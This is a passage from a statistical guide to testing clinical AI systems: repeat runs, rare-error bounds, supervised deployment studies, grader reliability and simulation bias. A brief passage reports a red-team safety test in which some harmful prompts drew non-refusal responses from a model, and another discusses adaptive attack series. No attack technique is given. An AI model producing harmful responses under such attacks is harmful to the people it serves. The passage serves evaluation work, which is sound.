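Precision changes little near the best number of runs, so a rough estimate of ρ is good enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same for their programming problems. Five runs per problem were best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If the true ratio were ten times higher, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than under the best design, and if it were ten times lower, the interval would be 9% wider.

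The best number of runs per case depends heavily on who plays the patient and who grades. If using actors as patients and doctors as graders brings the cost of a run to $150, the formula gives 1.2, and the hospital should run each case once. With an AI-played patient and an automatic grader, a run might cost 50 cents, and the formula gives 20. But five runs would be nearly as good, with a standard error of 3.3 points compared with 3.2 for 20 runs.

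Besides improving precision, repeating cases can help show why a system fails. A system that fails the smoker every time probably has a gap in its knowledge or instructions, while one that fails him in half of its runs can handle the case, but not reliably. The second problem may be easier to reduce, by having the system answer several times and taking the majority answer.

*LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* describes a test in which a language model assessed each patient three times and the most common answer counted as its decision. An error rate measured this way doesn't apply to a system that answers once. If the model gets a case wrong in 20% of single runs, the majority answer from three runs is wrong only about 10% of the time.

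### Several decisions in one encounter

Decisions within an encounter are clustered in the same way as runs of a case. In the chest-pain test, the cardiologists judged ten decisions in each of 20 encounters, and the system got 16 of the 200 wrong, or 8%. If the system misinterprets the patient's first answer, several later decisions may be wrong for the same reason. The design effect here is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per encounter and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same encounter. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 decisions give about as much information as 71 independent ones. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the decisions were independent.

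Even a weak correlation between decisions matters when each encounter contains many of them. The pharmacists' scribe had about 22 entries per recording, so a correlation of only 0.05 between entries in the same recording would roughly double the variance of its estimated error rate.

A study can include far more decisions than patients. In the gait study, the language model made 28 decisions about each child's walking pattern and 12 about possible operations, which came to 320 decisions for only eight children. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 222 clinical questions and checked whether quotations from guidelines supported the claims in the answers. One model, Claude Opus 5, made 658 claims, about three per answer, and its quotations fully supported 37.1% of them. The margin of error for that percentage should allow for claims in the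 same answer being right or wrong together.

Testers can account for both repeat runs and multiple decisions by calculating one error rate for each case, across all its runs and decisions. If every case has the same number of decisions and runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of these case rates divided by the square root of the number of cases. In the 50-case pilot, this gives 3.8 points without a separate estimate of ρ. If the number of decisions or runs varies a lot between cases, the cluster bootstrap is better.

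The cases may also come in groups. Bergamaschi and colleagues' 3,200 scenarios came from 354 articles, about nine from each. Resampling single scenarios is reasonable for a claim about the conditions in those articles, but a claim that also covers other conditions would require resampling whole articles. If the results of scenarios from the same article had a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error would be about 18% wider.

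Resampling whole groups only works with enough groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues' 50 tasks came from five families of similar tasks, and in some tests the models placed orders in only two or three of these families. When the researchers resampled whole families, two of the four intervals for how often the orders varied ran from 0% to 100%. Another interval was 100% to 100%, because the orders had varied in every task of all five families and so every resample gave the same result. A hospital that writes 138 cases from the records of three patients would have the same problem.

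## Testing for serious errors that are rare

Suppose the vendor repairs the chest-pain system, and the hospital tests the new version on 20 newly drawn emergencies. The system sends an ambulance to all 20. This is encouraging, but a system that misses one emergency in ten would still catch all 20 in 12% of such tests. A test with no errors gives only an upper bound on the error rate, and that bound is high when the test is small.

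### What a clean test proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the error rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

U is 13.9% for 20 cases and 4.9% for 60 cases. These figures are not estimates of the error rate, which could be zero.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/n is a shortcut that comes close to U for all but the smallest tests. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. For 20 patients it gives 15%, which is slightly too high.

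According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), it takes 29 trials without an error to bound the error rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. The table shows how often a system would complete tests of various sizes without an error.

| True error rate | 20 cases | 60 cases | 299 cases | 2,995 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
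| 5% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 5% |

Published bounds are sometimes two-sided, which makes them higher. Srivastava gives 6.0% for 60 clean trials, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each end. A better analysis can't reduce the number of trials by much. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors in vehicles, points out that the 3/n minimum applies to every test that is valid for any distribution of errors, as long as fewer errors never count against the system.

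The formula assumes that the testers drew the cases independently from the target population. If every caller in the 60 cases describes crushing pressure, the 4.9% bound doesn't cover callers who blame heartburn. More generally, Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that without some assumption linking the test cases to real use, a test that finds no errors places no upper bound on the error rate in use.

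If the hospital runs each of the 60 cases five times and sees no errors, the upper bound on the error rate depends on how correlated the runs of the same case are. The bound would be 1% if all 300 runs were independent, but it stays at 4.9% if the within-case correlation is 1. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be somewhere around 2% to 3%, depending on how the errors are spread over the cases. A test with no errors gives no information about the correlation, since every run had the same result. Unless the hospital has a good estimate from a similar system, it should count the 300 runs as only 60 trials.

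Kaur found prompts and responses mixed up in a published safety test. Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts, with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the rate per prompt. The company didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response can't be calculated.

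### How many errors to allow

To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the hospital can require 59 cases without a miss, or allow one miss in 93 cases, two in 124 or three in 153. A system with a true miss rate of 5% has the same small chance of passing under all four rules, but a good system's chance varies widely between them.

| Misses allowed | Cases | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
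|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 5% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 5% |

Testers can mistakenly pass a system that errs too often or fail one that is good enough. The test plans limit the first mistake, as the 5% column shows, and the other columns show how common the second one is. With 59 cases, the hospital would reject almost half of all systems that miss only 1% of emergencies. The best model in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues had a 2.9% rate of potential severe harm, which meets the 5% limit, but it would pass the 59-case plan only 18% of the time on a new set of similar cases.

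Even if the pass rule allows a miss, the hospital may well want the vendor to fix what caused it. The repaired system then needs a new test with new cases.

How strict the rule should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur works this out for a choice between two possible error rates. Suppose the hospital thinks the system is equally likely to err in 1% of cases, which is too often, or in 0.5%, which is acceptable. Suppose also that using the worse system would be a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. The test result should then shift the odds a hundredfold in favor of the lower rate, which takes 915 cases without an error. But a system with the acceptable rate would get through 915 cases without an error only 1% of the time, so this hospital needs a longer test that allows some errors.

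Higher confidence requires more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software controlling simulated robots, calculates that 45 clean trials are enough for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. A hospital that sets limits for five different errors may need more confidence in each so that all five bounds hold together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% risk among the limits in advance. With 1% for each, a 5% limit takes 90 clean cases instead of 59, but the same 90 cases can test for all five errors if each error could occur in every case.

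### Stopping early

Testers can stop as soon as the remaining cases can't change the decision. In the 93-case plan, the system fails at the second miss, whether that comes in case 12 or case 80. Testers may still prefer to run the remaining cases, because no patient is at risk in a simulation and the vendor can learn from further misses what else to repair.

Extending a test after a disappointing result raises the system's chance of passing. Suppose the testers planned 59 cases, found one miss, and decided to continue to 93 under the second rule. The system now has two chances to pass, and if its true rate is 5%, its overall probability of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%. If the testers are willing to work through all four rules in the table and stop at the first pass, the probability is 11%.

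*CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, which avoids wasting them on hopeless systems. With ordinary upper bounds, however, this again gives a system repeated chances to pass by luck. Testers can prevent this by scheduling the checks in advance and using a stricter limit at each one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks, but this requires modestly more trials.

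No stopping rule helps much when the tolerable rate is extremely low. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, according to the same paper. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program is correct for most inputs and draw test cases only from the rest. A hospital can do something similar by taking decisions away from the AI system, for instance with a fixed rule that connects every caller over 50 with chest pain to a nurse.

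### Deliberately dangerous cases

Testers can find rare failures much faster by writing cases that are likely to cause them. For example, a few callers to a general advice line might be having a heart attack but be convinced that it is indigestion. If testers write 50 such cases and the system recommends an antacid in ten of them, its failure rate on these cases is 20%. At that rate, ten such cases have an 89% chance of exposing the problem, compared with about 0.4% for ten calls drawn at random from the line.

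To turn the 20% into an error rate in use, the hospital has to multiply it by how often such callers phone. Doctors read the records of 4,000 randomly chosen calls and find eight:

8/4,000 × 10/50 = 0.04%, or one call in 2,500

Both fractions are uncertain, and the uncertainties combine. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of the product is roughly

(1/10 − 1/50) + (1/8 − 1/4,000) = 0.205

The square root is 0.45, which gives a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.097%. For a line with 100,000 calls a year, this means about 40 of these errors a year, with a range of 16 to 97. If the hospital knew the frequency of such calls exactly, the range would be 23 to 70. If it instead tested an unlimited number of simulated callers, the range would still be 20 to 80. Reading 16,000 call records instead of 4,000 would narrow the original range slightly more than unlimited testing would.

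The frequency may also be too low, because a nurse who believed the caller's own explanation will have written "indigestion" in the record. The count of eight will miss these patients unless someone follows up what happened to them. The 0.04% also covers only one dangerous situation, and the hospital has to add the errors from all the others, including those that nobody thought of.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a medical AI on thousands of simulated patients, some of them deliberately difficult. One is a 33-year-old whose lips have swollen overnight. Some blood pressure drugs cause this kind of swelling, but she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if the AI asks directly. Under adversarial conditions, training raised diagnostic accuracy from 81.0% to 88.0% and reduced missed warning signs by 31%. This is good evidence that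 the training helped with difficult patients. The remaining 12% is the misdiagnosis rate under those conditions, not for ordinary patients, and Liévin and colleagues call for validation in real workflows.

Surviving a set of dangerous cases is weak evidence that a system is safe unless those cases would have exposed a bad system. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same procedure on a system known to have the fault being tested for. Suppose a series of attacks breaks 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Surviving the series then multiplies the odds that a system is acceptable by 9. If the attacks instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, and still 90% of dangerous ones, surviving would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Kaur also warns against counting each attack as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the previous answer, the whole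 series counts as one trial.

### Moving to supervised use

Simulation becomes impractical when the tolerable error rate is low enough. Bounding the error rate at 0.1% would take 2,995 cases, which would cost about $660,000 at the earlier budget's $220 for a case and one graded run. A network of clinics can see that many patients in three days. Real use is also the only way to learn how often the dangerous situations arise.

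Supervision has to keep patients safe during this step. If simulation has only ruled out miss rates above 5%, and a nurse who listens to every call would catch nine out of ten misses, up to 0.5% of emergencies could still be missed. Before the first real call, the hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients after it had done well with actors. AMIE took histories by text chat from 100 patients who had urgent care appointments in Boston within the next five days. A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to interrupt if, for example, the conversation could lead to clinical harm. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and reviewed all the data.

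The supervisors never had to stop a chat. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3% for patients like these. The study provides almost no evidence about missed emergencies, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The researchers also switched to a faster language model halfway through. Supervisors stopped none of the roughly 50 chats with the second model, so its rate could be as high as 5.8%.

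### The Penda Health study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal, but they make the decisions. Penda had audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version, which worked only when a clinician asked for advice, and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score. That gives an upper bound of 3% on the earlier version's rate of unsafe advice.

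Penda then gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", analysing every visit but showing the clinician nothing. Shadow mode is a useful step between simulation and supervised use because it records what a system would have advised about real patients without affecting their care. It can't show how clinicians would respond to the advice.

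The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study and makes the model the tool uses, drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and had physicians rate the records without knowing which clinicians had seen the tool's advice. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). A few thousand visits were enough to detect these differences because the errors were common. The published figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error.

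The study was too small to detect a difference in how patients fared. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would have required answers from about 24,000 patients per group, even ignoring the similarity between patients of the same clinician, but the researchers had fewer than 8,000.

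The study relied on staff reports to identify serious harm. Staff reported 12 cases, including one death in each group, and the tool's advice caused none of them. The AI group had 20,589 visits, so if staff reported every harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful advice would be about one visit in 6,900. If they reported only one harm in ten, the bound would be about one in 690.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed with a randomized trial of 9,691 patients at Penda, this time with treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So even a trial of almost 10,000 patients couldn't establish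 whether the tool prevents an outcome that affects about one patient in 50.

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert, and judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That figure is useful for assessing red alerts, but a review of red alerts cannot find the worst mistake such a tool can make, which is to show green for a dangerous plan.

### Which encounters to review

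Testers can rarely review every output from supervised use, and the way they select outputs matters as much as the number they select. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe in California. Thirty-one physicians used it to produce 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. They found an error that could cause serious harm in 19 of the reviewed notes (5.3%).

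If the 356 notes were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 3.4% to 8.2%. A sample this size would have a 97% chance of including at least one case of an error that occurs in 1% of notes, but only a 30% chance if the error occurs in 0.1%.

But the notes weren't a random sample. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot. The project team asked each of them to review ten notes on each of two days within three weeks, but most reviewed fewer than 20 in all, despite reminders. Perhaps they skipped the reviews on busy days, when people talk over each other and the scribe is more likely to make mistakes. Or perhaps they chose to review notes in which they had noticed something wrong. If a note with a serious error was half as likely as other notes to be reviewed, the true rate was about 10%. If it was twice as likely, the true rate was 2.7%. Both rates fall outside the interval for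 sampling error, and reviewing more notes in the same way wouldn't remove this bias.

The sample also underrepresented heavy users. One physician produced 809 notes and another ten, but Taylor's team asked both for the same number of reviews. The team could correct for this by weighting each physician's error rate by the number of notes they produced, as with strata, but it couldn't correct for physicians choosing which notes to review.

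It is safer to let a computer draw the notes at random and to follow up every one that a physician fails to review. The hospital can still look at suspicious notes, such as those that the physician rewrote heavily, as long as it counts their errors separately from those in the other notes. Suppose the hospital reviews all 500 suspicious notes out of 7,545 and finds serious errors in 50. It also reviews 300 of the other 7,045, chosen at random, and finds serious errors in six, or 2%. The estimated total is 50 + 0.02 × 7,045 = 191 notes, an error rate of 2.5%. Pooling the 800 reviewed notes would instead give 7%.

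## Choosing graders and correcting for their mistakes

A measured error rate depends on the grader as well as the system, because an error is counted only if the grader recognizes it. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had an AI grader and three clinicians look for overconfident answers to clinical questions, such as a firm diagnosis when important information was missing. The AI grader rated 44% of the answers unsafe, while the clinicians, by majority vote, rated 6.7% unsafe.

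The choice of grader can reverse a comparison. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small language models to grade the same chatbot answers to mental health questions. Based on one model's grades, the chatbot appeared to recommend medical care more often when patients gave few details than when they described everything carefully, but based on another's, it appeared to do so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Agreement among the graders was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118.

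### How much human graders differ

In a mini-CEX (mini clinical evaluation exercise), an assessor watches a trainee with a patient and rates skills such as interviewing and clinical judgment on a nine-point scale. *A laboratory study on the reliability estimations of the mini-CEX* (Alves de Lima, Conde and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2006 study by Margolis and colleagues in which eight trained physicians rated videotapes of ten examinees. The assessors differed from one another more than the examinees did. One assessor rating ten encounters gave a reliability of 0.39, while ten assessors rating one encounter each gave 0.83.

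Alves de Lima and colleagues had three assessors rate 21 cardiology residents, each of whom saw the same three standardized patients. Differences between residents accounted for 28% of the variance and differences in the assessors' strictness for 18%. Case specificity accounted for only 9%, whereas in most OSCEs it accounts for more than the assessors do. The researchers suggest that broad ratings of a whole consultation generalize well across cases but depend heavily on the assessor's personal judgment.

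About nine encounters were enough for a reliability of 0.80 when a different assessor graded each one, but 15 were not enough when the same assessor graded them all. The variance component for residents was 0.484, and the component for assessors favoring particular residents was 0.121. As with the raters in Brennan's writing test, the second component limits reliability, so with one assessor the coefficient cannot exceed 0.484/(0.484 + 0.121), or 0.80, however many encounters there are.

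Averaging several graders' ratings makes them more reliable. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 207 consultations between medical students and an AI-played patient. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.58 to 0.66, depending on the skill rated. The average of all three had a reliability of 0.80 to 0.85, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

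Graders should score each case separately before they discuss it, because discussion can raise or lower their scores. In *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, 12 examiners scored the same three candidates, first alone and then in pairs. Their individual scores differed by up to 30 points on one candidate. Pairs agreed more closely, but they gave the weakest candidate an average of 34 points, compared with 29 when the same examiners scored alone.

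Some graders agree much better than this. Two senior orthopedic physicians who used the mini-CEX in *Application and evaluation of a virtual patient system* had single-rater reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.94. A hospital therefore has to measure agreement between its own graders on its own cases.

### The ceiling with a single grader

AI graders are cheap enough to mark thousands of encounters, but using only one has the same limitation as using only one human assessor. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies generalizability theory with the AI system in place of the student.

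Some graders favor particular systems, perhaps because they give long answers higher scores. The resulting error shrinks with the number of graders but not with the number of questions.

With one grader and unlimited questions, it is the only error left, and the generalizability coefficient reaches its ceiling. With s for system and j for grader (or "judge"):

ceiling = σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

To measure this ceiling, Anand tested 42 systems, pairing each of 14 language models with three sets of instructions. Nine AI graders scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, for about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely.

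| Question set | Ceiling, all nine graders | Graders needed for 0.80 | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

The ceilings are for one grader, and the numbers of graders needed are for 30 questions. The full group of nine included an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate of another grader. Without these three, the ceilings were considerably higher, although the one for MT-Bench was still just below 0.80.

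Better instructions also helped. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions and ten-point scale, with model answers for some of the questions, the ceiling for that benchmark rose from 0.62 to 0.80. This supports giving graders of a clinical test a scoring sheet and the correct handling of each case.

The ceiling rose to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems and four graders, where graders only had to choose the better of two answers. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so testers have to show every pair in both orders. This method could help a hospital choose between two products, but it can't provide an error rate, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

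The algebra applies to any test, but the figures come from general chat benchmarks in a preprint by a single author. Graders who look for a clearly defined clinical error may agree with each other more than graders who rate overall chat quality, and a hospital would need a pilot with several graders to find out.

### Strict and lenient graders

Anand's ceiling accounts only for relative error, so it leaves out differences in the graders' overall strictness. To estimate an error rate, the hospital also has to add the variance in strictness divided by the number of graders. More cases don't reduce this term either.

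Differences between graders can be the largest source of variance in an estimated error rate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders decide whether 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark were safe. Overall differences between the graders contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated rate, and disagreements about particular responses contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the graders' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. In this test and another on political texts, standard errors that ignored such differences were 53% to 70% too small.

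Ordinary confidence intervals become more misleading as a test grows. Suppose a system errs in 10% of encounters and the testers use one grader. Graders are right on average, but some are stricter than others, so the measured rate varies between graders with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval that allows only for sampling error would contain the true rate in 90% of tests with 100 encounters, 60% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000.

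Graders can also share a mistake, and averaging their grades doesn't remove it. Anand compared AI graders with human experts on a set of news summaries. Going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

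A grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of error-free encounters it passes. Suppose a system errs in 2% of encounters, and an AI grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 encounters, the grader catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 encounters. The measured error rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, although the grader classifies about 95% of the encounters correctly.

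Testers who know both figures can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The hospital has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of encounters for which it also has clinicians' verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls for intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both the test and the validation sample. With m for the measured rate, p for the corrected rate and n for the number of encounters in the test, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

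[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁]/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

n₀ is the number of validation encounters without an error, and n₁ is the number with one. The table gives the standard error for the example, with 1,000 test encounters and 50 validation encounters that contain an error.

| Error-free encounters in the validation sample | Standard error of the corrected rate |
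|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points |
| No correction needed (perfect grader) | 0.4 points |

With 100 error-free encounters, the 95% interval for the corrected rate extends more than 5 points either way, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 2%. The hospital would expect five false alarms among those 100. If it saw three, the corrected rate would be 4.3%, and if it saw seven, the corrected rate would be negative. The grader's sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the same measured rate would give a corrected rate of 2.3% instead of 2%.

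*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates become unstable when the grader is weak, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then small. Afrasyab's AI grader had a specificity of 55%, so it would report an error rate of 45% for a system that never made the error.

The same paper advises against using one validation sample for several systems without good reason. Suppose two systems both err in 2% of encounters, but one gives long answers that reduce the grader's specificity from 95% to 92%. The measured error rate for that system is 9.6%. If the hospital corrects this rate using the other system's specificity, it gets 5.5% and wrongly concludes that the system errs almost three times as often as the other.

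Sensitivity matters more when a test finds no errors. If the chest-pain system handles 60 emergencies and the grader reports no misses, the upper bound is 4.9% with a perfect grader. With a grader that catches 80% of misses, the bound is 4.9%/0.8, or 6.1%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would then take 74 emergencies instead of 59, all without a reported miss.

### Finding out how often a grader is wrong

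A random validation sample contains few errors to test the grader on. If the system errs in 2% of encounters, 200 encounters will include about four errors. Afrasyab therefore added a set of 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe, for example because the question left out important details. It did not use the AI grader's marks to choose them, because that would have biased the estimate of the grader's sensitivity. The clinicians judged only six of the 72 answers unsafe. The AI grader caught all six, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%.

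Testers can plant errors to get more of them for checking graders. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with 193 correct sequences of actions in a simulated medical record system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six AI graders marked the originals and the copies. When the graders saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct originals and couldn't tell them from the faulty copies. When they also saw the actions and the record data, they flagged only 7% of the originals and far more of the copies, so a grader should see the whole encounter.

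A majority vote of Ghafouri's graders caught 87% of the planted errors. Adding a computer program that checked the actions against fixed rules raised this to 97%. Although MedGemma is adapted for medicine, it did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself, so the validation sample should also include real errors that clinicians have found. It should include harmless changes too. Ghafouri made 60 copies with harmless changes, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to check that graders weren't reacting to just any alteration.

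Agreement statistics are a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity when errors are rare. The experts in Yang and colleagues' study judged that at least 99.8% of the AI-played patient's messages followed the script, yet their kappa was about zero because there were almost no violations to agree on. A high kappa can also mislead. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, an AI grader and human graders checked whether a simulated patient's statements matched its medical profile. Their kappa was 0.78 overall but 0.24 for the details the researchers had deliberately altered.

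A reliability coefficient calculated from the grader's own marks is even weaker evidence of its accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model check short science answers against lists of ten points. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so it reflected the answers and not the grader. Comparing the marks one by one showed that the model accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In a clinical test, a grader like this would overlook some omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. The model made 25 of its 85 mistakes on just five of the 130 points on Zhu's lists, so rewriting a few lines of a scoring sheet might improve a grader considerably.

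### A grading plan for 1,000 encounters

The hospital should write its definition of an error before the test and try it on pilot transcripts. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as when the chest-pain system tells the smoker to see his doctor tomorrow and then, two messages later, to call an ambulance. If the system gives its advice as one of a few fixed categories, a simple program can compare it with the correct answer, and the hospital needs graders only for the rest of the conversation.

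Two clinicians grade the same sample of transcripts without seeing each other's marks or an AI grader's, and a third settles their disagreements. A single clinician isn't a safe reference. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), two clinicians judged how much transcription errors changed the clinical meaning of a conversation, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.505. One clinician matched the agreed answers 94% of the time, the other 80%, and an AI grader 90%.

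The hospital uses this sample, together with the planted errors, to choose its AI graders. It should choose graders from different model families, because those from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes. In one of Anand's comparisons, five graders disagreed about twice as much across families as within them. Using the same model through two providers added almost nothing. Repeat marks can also be worthless if they are stored copies of the original response, as 99.8% of Anand's repeats were at first.

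A grader from the same family as the tested system might favor it. Anand found such self-preference, but it explained less than 5% of the variance from graders favoring particular systems. Using a grader from another family avoids this bias.

The AI graders then mark all 1,000 encounters, and clinicians read every encounter that at least one of them has flagged. This includes all the encounters on which the graders disagree. As in the review of suspicious scribe notes, they also read a random share of the rest, mixed in with the flagged encounters so that they don't know which are which. Suppose the graders flag 120 encounters, and the clinicians confirm an error in 18. They also read 200 of the other 880 and find one error. The estimated number of errors is

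18 + 880 × 1/200 = 22.4, or 2.2% of the encounters

If the clinicians had found no errors among the 200, the upper bound for the unflagged encounters would have been 1.5%, or about 13 further errors.

This plan doesn't require estimates of the graders' sensitivity and specificity, because the clinicians' verdicts replace the AI graders' marks. It is also more precise. If the system errs in 2% of encounters and the graders flag 18 of the 20 errors, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if the clinicians read 320 encounters chosen entirely at random and 1.5 for the correction formula with 500 error-free validation encounters.

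The clinicians can miss errors too, so the hospital should have at least two of them read each encounter in the random share, where one overlooked error changes the estimate by 0.44 points. It should publish the raw error rate from the AI graders next to the final one, along with the graders' versions and instructions. If a provider updates one of the graders before the next test, the hospital has to validate that grader again.

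## Checking whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones

Even with perfect graders, the test only measures the system's error rate with simulated patients, and the hospital wants to know the rate with real ones. The difference between these two rates is the simulation bias:

measured rate − real rate = sampling error + simulation bias

If p is the error rate with simulated patients, the average squared error over many tests of n cases is

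p(1 − p)/n + bias²

The table uses the earlier example of a system that errs in 10% of encounters with polite AI-played patients and 15% with real ones, a bias of −5 percentage points. The typical total error is the square root of the average squared error. The last column shows how often a 95% Wilson interval contains the error rate with real patients.

| Simulated encounters | Standard error | Typical total error | Intervals that contain the real rate |
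|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 8.4 points | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.8 points | 68% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 5.2 points | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 5.0 points | under 0.1% |

With more than 36 simulated encounters, the bias contributes more to the total error than sampling does. A random sample of 51 real encounters would have a standard error of 5 points, so it would be as accurate as an unlimited number of simulated ones.

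### Psychiatrists and AI-played patients in the same scenarios

The hospital could subtract the bias if it knew how large it was. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, show how large it can be. They used AI-played patients to train a small Google language model to interview psychiatric patients by text, and compared it with the original model in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, one of 32 psychiatrists played the same patient with both models, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which model was which. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the 120 transcripts, with one grader for each.

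An AI grader then marked the same transcripts, along with 480 encounters in which a language model played the patients, four for each model in each scenario. The table gives the improvement from training, measured as the average difference between the two models' scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

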